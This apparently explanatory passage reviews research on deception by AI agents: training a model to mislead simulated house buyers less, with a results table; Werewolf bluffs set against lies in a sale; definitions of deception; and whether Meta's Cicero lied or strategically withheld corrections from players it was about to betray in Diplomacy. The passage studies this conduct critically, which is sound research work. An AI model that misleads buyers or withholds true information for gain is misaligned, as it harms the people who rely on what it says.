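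The researchers then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to mislead buyers less in the house task. One of their methods, KTO, trains the model on examples marked as good or bad.

| Version | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama 70B, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 27B, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Imitation of filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
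| KTO for task reward | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO for low deception | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| PPO for low deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

PPO cut belief misalignment by 78% compared with the instruction-tuned model, while telling a model to be truthful did not work reliably. Abdulhai and colleagues say that PPO did this without significantly reducing performance, but the task reward fell by a quarter. Given the reported spread, that drop would be about four standard errors even with only 100 dialogues per version, and their test set had 2,400.

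The training procedure, rather than honesty, may have caused the fall by damaging the model's sales skills. KTO training for task reward alone also scored 0.40, and training for low deception instead lowered the score by only another 0.01. A version trained with PPO for task reward alone would help settle this, but the researchers don't report one. Imitating filtered dialogues halved belief misalignment and barely reduced task reward, so considerable improvement seems possible without much loss. Some loss is also appropriate, because a buyer who needs a garage shouldn't agree to view a house without one.

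The method requires the trainer to know both the facts and what the listener believes, which is easier in a simulation. Here a language model supplied the beliefs of a listener who had no reason to suspect deception, so the trained seller might still mislead people who draw different conclusions from the same words.

### Lies that a game invites

A Werewolf who claims to be the Seer is playing the game as intended. Everyone has agreed to rules under which two players must hide who they are, and a Werewolf who refused to mislead anyone would let their partner down. In the house task, nobody asks the seller to deceive, and a real buyer would not have agreed to be deceived. Haggling falls in between, because buyers are expected to hide how much they would pay, but a buyer who invents a market price is making a false statement of fact.

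Bluffs in Werewolf therefore show that an agent can deceive when a game calls for it, but they are weak evidence that it would lie in a sale. The house task and the bidding contests are better evidence, since the models there misled people while doing ordinary commercial work.

Definitions differ on whether both kinds count as deception. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Their definition covers both a Werewolf's bluff and a seller's lie, and it doesn't require intention. Abdulhai and colleagues write that philosophers have long disagreed about this, with some holding that deception must be intentional and others counting even letting someone keep a false belief.

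A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), starts from animal signalling theory. It argues that systems with enough capability and incentive "inevitably" deceive when outside conditions trigger it. The evidence here supports a weaker claim. Incentives made deception more common in several experiments, but different training on the same task made it much rarer.

### Was Cicero honest?

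Cicero is the most disputed case. Bakhtin and colleagues write that their planner made Cicero's dialogue "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", in a game where dishonesty is common. Rock Paper Shotgun went further in the headline of *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*, saying that Cicero never "intentionally" lies. Park and colleagues, however, list Cicero among the AI systems that have learned to deceive humans.

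Meta's claim rests mainly on the intents, since Cicero bases each message on the moves it plans at that moment. Bakhtin and colleagues say that this choice maximises its honesty. They acknowledge that some messages still contradicted Cicero's plans. If their test sample was typical, slightly under 1% of the messages that passed the consistency check contradicted them.

But Cicero recalculates its plan every time it sends or receives a message, and it plays the latest version. Suppose Cicero is playing France and tells Germany that the French army in Burgundy will move to Belgium. This is Cicero's current plan, so the message is sincere. Russia then tells Cicero that it will attack Germany from the east. Moving into Munich now scores higher than moving to Belgium, so Cicero attacks Germany. Germany has relied on a statement that was true when Cicero made it but no longer matched Cicero's orders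 when they were revealed.

Both sides can describe this case correctly. Cicero's message matched its plan, so it did not lie in the usual sense. But Germany ended up with a false belief that helped France, and Park and colleagues' definition is about such beliefs. Whether the case meets that definition depends on the word "systematic". A single change of plan after unexpected news would not qualify, but Cicero's design makes such changes predictable. When it chooses its orders, it can depart from what it said for even a small gain in expected score. A person who made promises on those terms without saying so would soon be considered unreliable.

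People also break promises in Diplomacy, and the rough figures in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* don't suggest that Cicero was less reliable than its opponents. The figures include broken promises whether or not the speaker was sincere, so they are relevant to both Park and colleagues' charge and Meta's claim. They exclude misleading silence and false statements about anything other than moves.

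Meta's defence is weakest when Cicero stays silent. Once the plan has changed, Cicero could write to Germany again to correct its earlier message, but its value-based filter would give that warning a low score because it would help Germany defend Munich. This fits Markus Zijlstra's recollection that Cicero stopped writing to players it was about to betray. An agent can therefore avoid false statements and still withhold true ones because they score low.

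Researchers could measure how often this happened by comparing Cicero's plan at the time of each message with its final orders. They could then count the messages that were true when sent but became false before the deadline, and that Cicero never corrected.
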